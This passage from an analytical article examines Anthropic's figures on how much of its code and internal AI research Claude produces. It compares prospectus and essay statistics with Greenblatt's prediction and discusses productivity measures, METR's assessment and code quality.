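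The starting figure may also be too low, because Anthropic's staff used to copy short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors, and pasted code is hard to trace.

The Decoder covered the essay under a headline about Claude writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code. That figure was the leaders' estimate, and the measured share was lower.

### The securities filing

Four months later, Anthropic gave a higher figure in its prospectus, the document an American company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to the amended version of 2 November, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes in Spanish, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

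Anthropic didn't define "contribution", and Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that it could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. Montoro adds that Anthropic didn't disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes, and that the company warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, since investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but its wording is loose enough to be true in several ways.

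The September figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the one for May. If "contribution" means a merged line, Claude's share may have risen by several percentage points over the summer. If Anthropic was using its leaders' broader count, the share was already 90 percent or more in June, and the filing shows no change. A count of pull requests would differ from both.

| Period | Months after the prediction | Claude's share | What Anthropic counted |
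|---|---|---|---|
| Before Claude Code's release in February 2025 | | Low single digits | Merged code |
| May 2026 | About 14 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | About 18 | Over 90% | "Contributions", undefined |

Greenblatt had expected the share of merged code to reach 90 percent between 9 and 15 months after the prediction. The May figure falls near the end of that range, but it doesn't show whether he was right, because "more than 80 percent" is a minimum and the generated lines lower it. If the September figure refers to merged lines, Claude had passed 90 percent by the eighteenth month.

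Neither figure shows what the share was in the summer of 2025, and there is no reason to expect that it rose at a constant rate. It could have jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and then levelled off, or stayed low until stronger models arrived that autumn. A constant rise from 3 percent in February 2025 to 82 percent in May 2026 would put the share at roughly 40 percent in September 2025, not far from Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent for October. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the monthly figures, if its records go back that far.

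### Why a share of code is not a productivity gain

Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day before using AI, and Claude now writes 90 percent of the engineer's code. The engineer may be writing 10 lines a day while Claude writes 90, which leaves the total unchanged. Or the engineer may still be writing 100 lines a day while Claude adds 900, which makes the total ten times as large.

Even in the first case the engineer saves some time, but how much depends on how long the typing used to take. If typing took 30 percent of the working day and Claude does nine-tenths of it instantly, the same work takes 73 percent as long, so the engineer works less than 1.4 times as fast as before. Reading and correcting Claude's code would reduce that gain. In the second case the gain depends on what the extra 900 lines are worth.

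Greenblatt guessed in his Redwood Research post that having AI write 90 percent of the code would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. He argued that AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code much more than it raises useful output. He thought the gain would be especially small if engineers were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their own product. Anthropic's engineers had both reasons to use it heavily.

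A reader of the post objected that if one counts only code that engineers commit, a gain this small would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a lot. The reader would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold. But correct code can still have little value. Greenblatt's example was web interfaces for viewing experiment results, which employees might now build more of because doing so takes so little effort.

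Some of the extra work is clearly valuable, though. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have done it without Claude, so Claude shouldn't be credited with saving four years of wages, but customers did get a more reliable service.

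Anthropic's figures for output are much higher than Greenblatt's guess. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began rising in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

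In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed 130 employees from its research teams, who estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The survey asked them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which leaves out most of the easily produced extra code that worried Greenblatt. The median estimate was about fourfold. Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and because research by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

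A gain of more than twofold by the spring of 2026 seems likely, at least for research staff, because the survey's respondents were describing their own work, which Greenblatt was guessing at from outside. The survey doesn't refute his estimate, though, since he was writing five months earlier about weaker models.

### From eightfold to 45-fold

Anthropic reported in the prospectus that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If this figure belongs to the same series as the earlier eightfold figure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

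Part of the jump may come from a change in the kind of average. Suppose nine out of ten engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024, and the tenth, who runs many copies of Claude at once, merges 380 times as much. The typical engineer then merges 8 times as much, but the average is just over 45 times. Anthropic's essay uses the eightfold figure both for the "typical engineer" and for engineers "on average", so it's unclear which Anthropic meant.

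The output figures also suggest that engineers did not type all of the remaining code themselves. If Claude wrote 80 percent of an eightfold output, the other 20 percent is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing 60 percent more code than before. Much of the remainder is probably generated code, or code by Claude that the attribution system missed, as the footnote suggests. The 1.6 is only a rough guide, because the calculation applies a share for the whole company to what may be a typical engineer's output.

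The same calculation gives a stranger result for the third quarter, when a tenth of the 45-fold output would be 4.5 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Claude would have had to write about 98 percent of the lines for the rest to be no more than an engineer's entire 2024 output. That is possible, since Anthropic said "more than 90 percent". Generated files may also have grown along with everything else, or the company may have measured contributions in one unit and volume in another.

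According to Montoro, Anthropic presents the 45-fold figure as evidence that Claude amplifies its employees' work. If the figure were a literal productivity gain, an engineer would now finish in one day what used to take nine working weeks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of a real gain, but they don't claim one that large. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as each adopted new AI tools, so the increase can't come only from hiring more productive people. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

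### Writing the code and leading the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. This is closer to what people usually mean by automation. The paper also covers how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

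IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises.

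By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, including tasks where people made most of the decisions. That figure is easy to confuse with the share of code Claude wrote.

The February figure is more telling. In January, Anthropic's spokesperson had said Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code, yet Claude was leading almost none of the research and development. That roughly matches the division of labour Amodei described in March 2025, with programmers still deciding what to build and how. A high AI share of code is therefore poor evidence that AI is close to doing the whole job. The 26 percent figure also has a weakness, because Claude was rating work done by Claude, and a small change in how it distinguished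 collaborating from leading could change the figure a lot.

Outsiders have had some access to the underlying evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to interpret it.

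### Was the code any good?

Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company counted code as good if it worked and another engineer could understand it and build on it. It acknowledged in its essay that the staff didn't all agree, but stated the change as fact in a highlighted sentence on the same page. The prediction window had closed before late 2025, so if that view was right, the code Claude wrote that summer, whatever its share, was probably worse than what the engineers would have written.

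Anthropic also has measurements of whether the code works. Its staff corrected Claude or took over from it less often over the year to mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months from about 26 percent. Anthropic used another Claude to classify which sessions succeeded, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

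Claude also checks new code for bugs and security flaws before Anthropic merges it. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. People had missed those bugs, so the check is useful, but it can't replace human review yet. People are already struggling to keep up with the volume of code to review.

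Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026. The release included a source map, a debugging file from which anyone can recover a program's original text. Outside programmers could see how the team had organised the code, how readable it was and whether it contained obvious mistakes. They could not check Cherny's or Krieger's percentages, because a source map does not record who changed the files.

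Even that history would have named only the person who committed each change, and perhaps Claude as co-author, without showing which of them wrote a particular line. A classifier like the one Daniotti and colleagues built might have given a rough estimate, but they trained theirs on Python, and Claude Code is mostly TypeScript. The leaked code was also ten months newer than Cherny's first estimate, and the team had been replacing code so quickly that much of what it had in May 2025 was probably gone.
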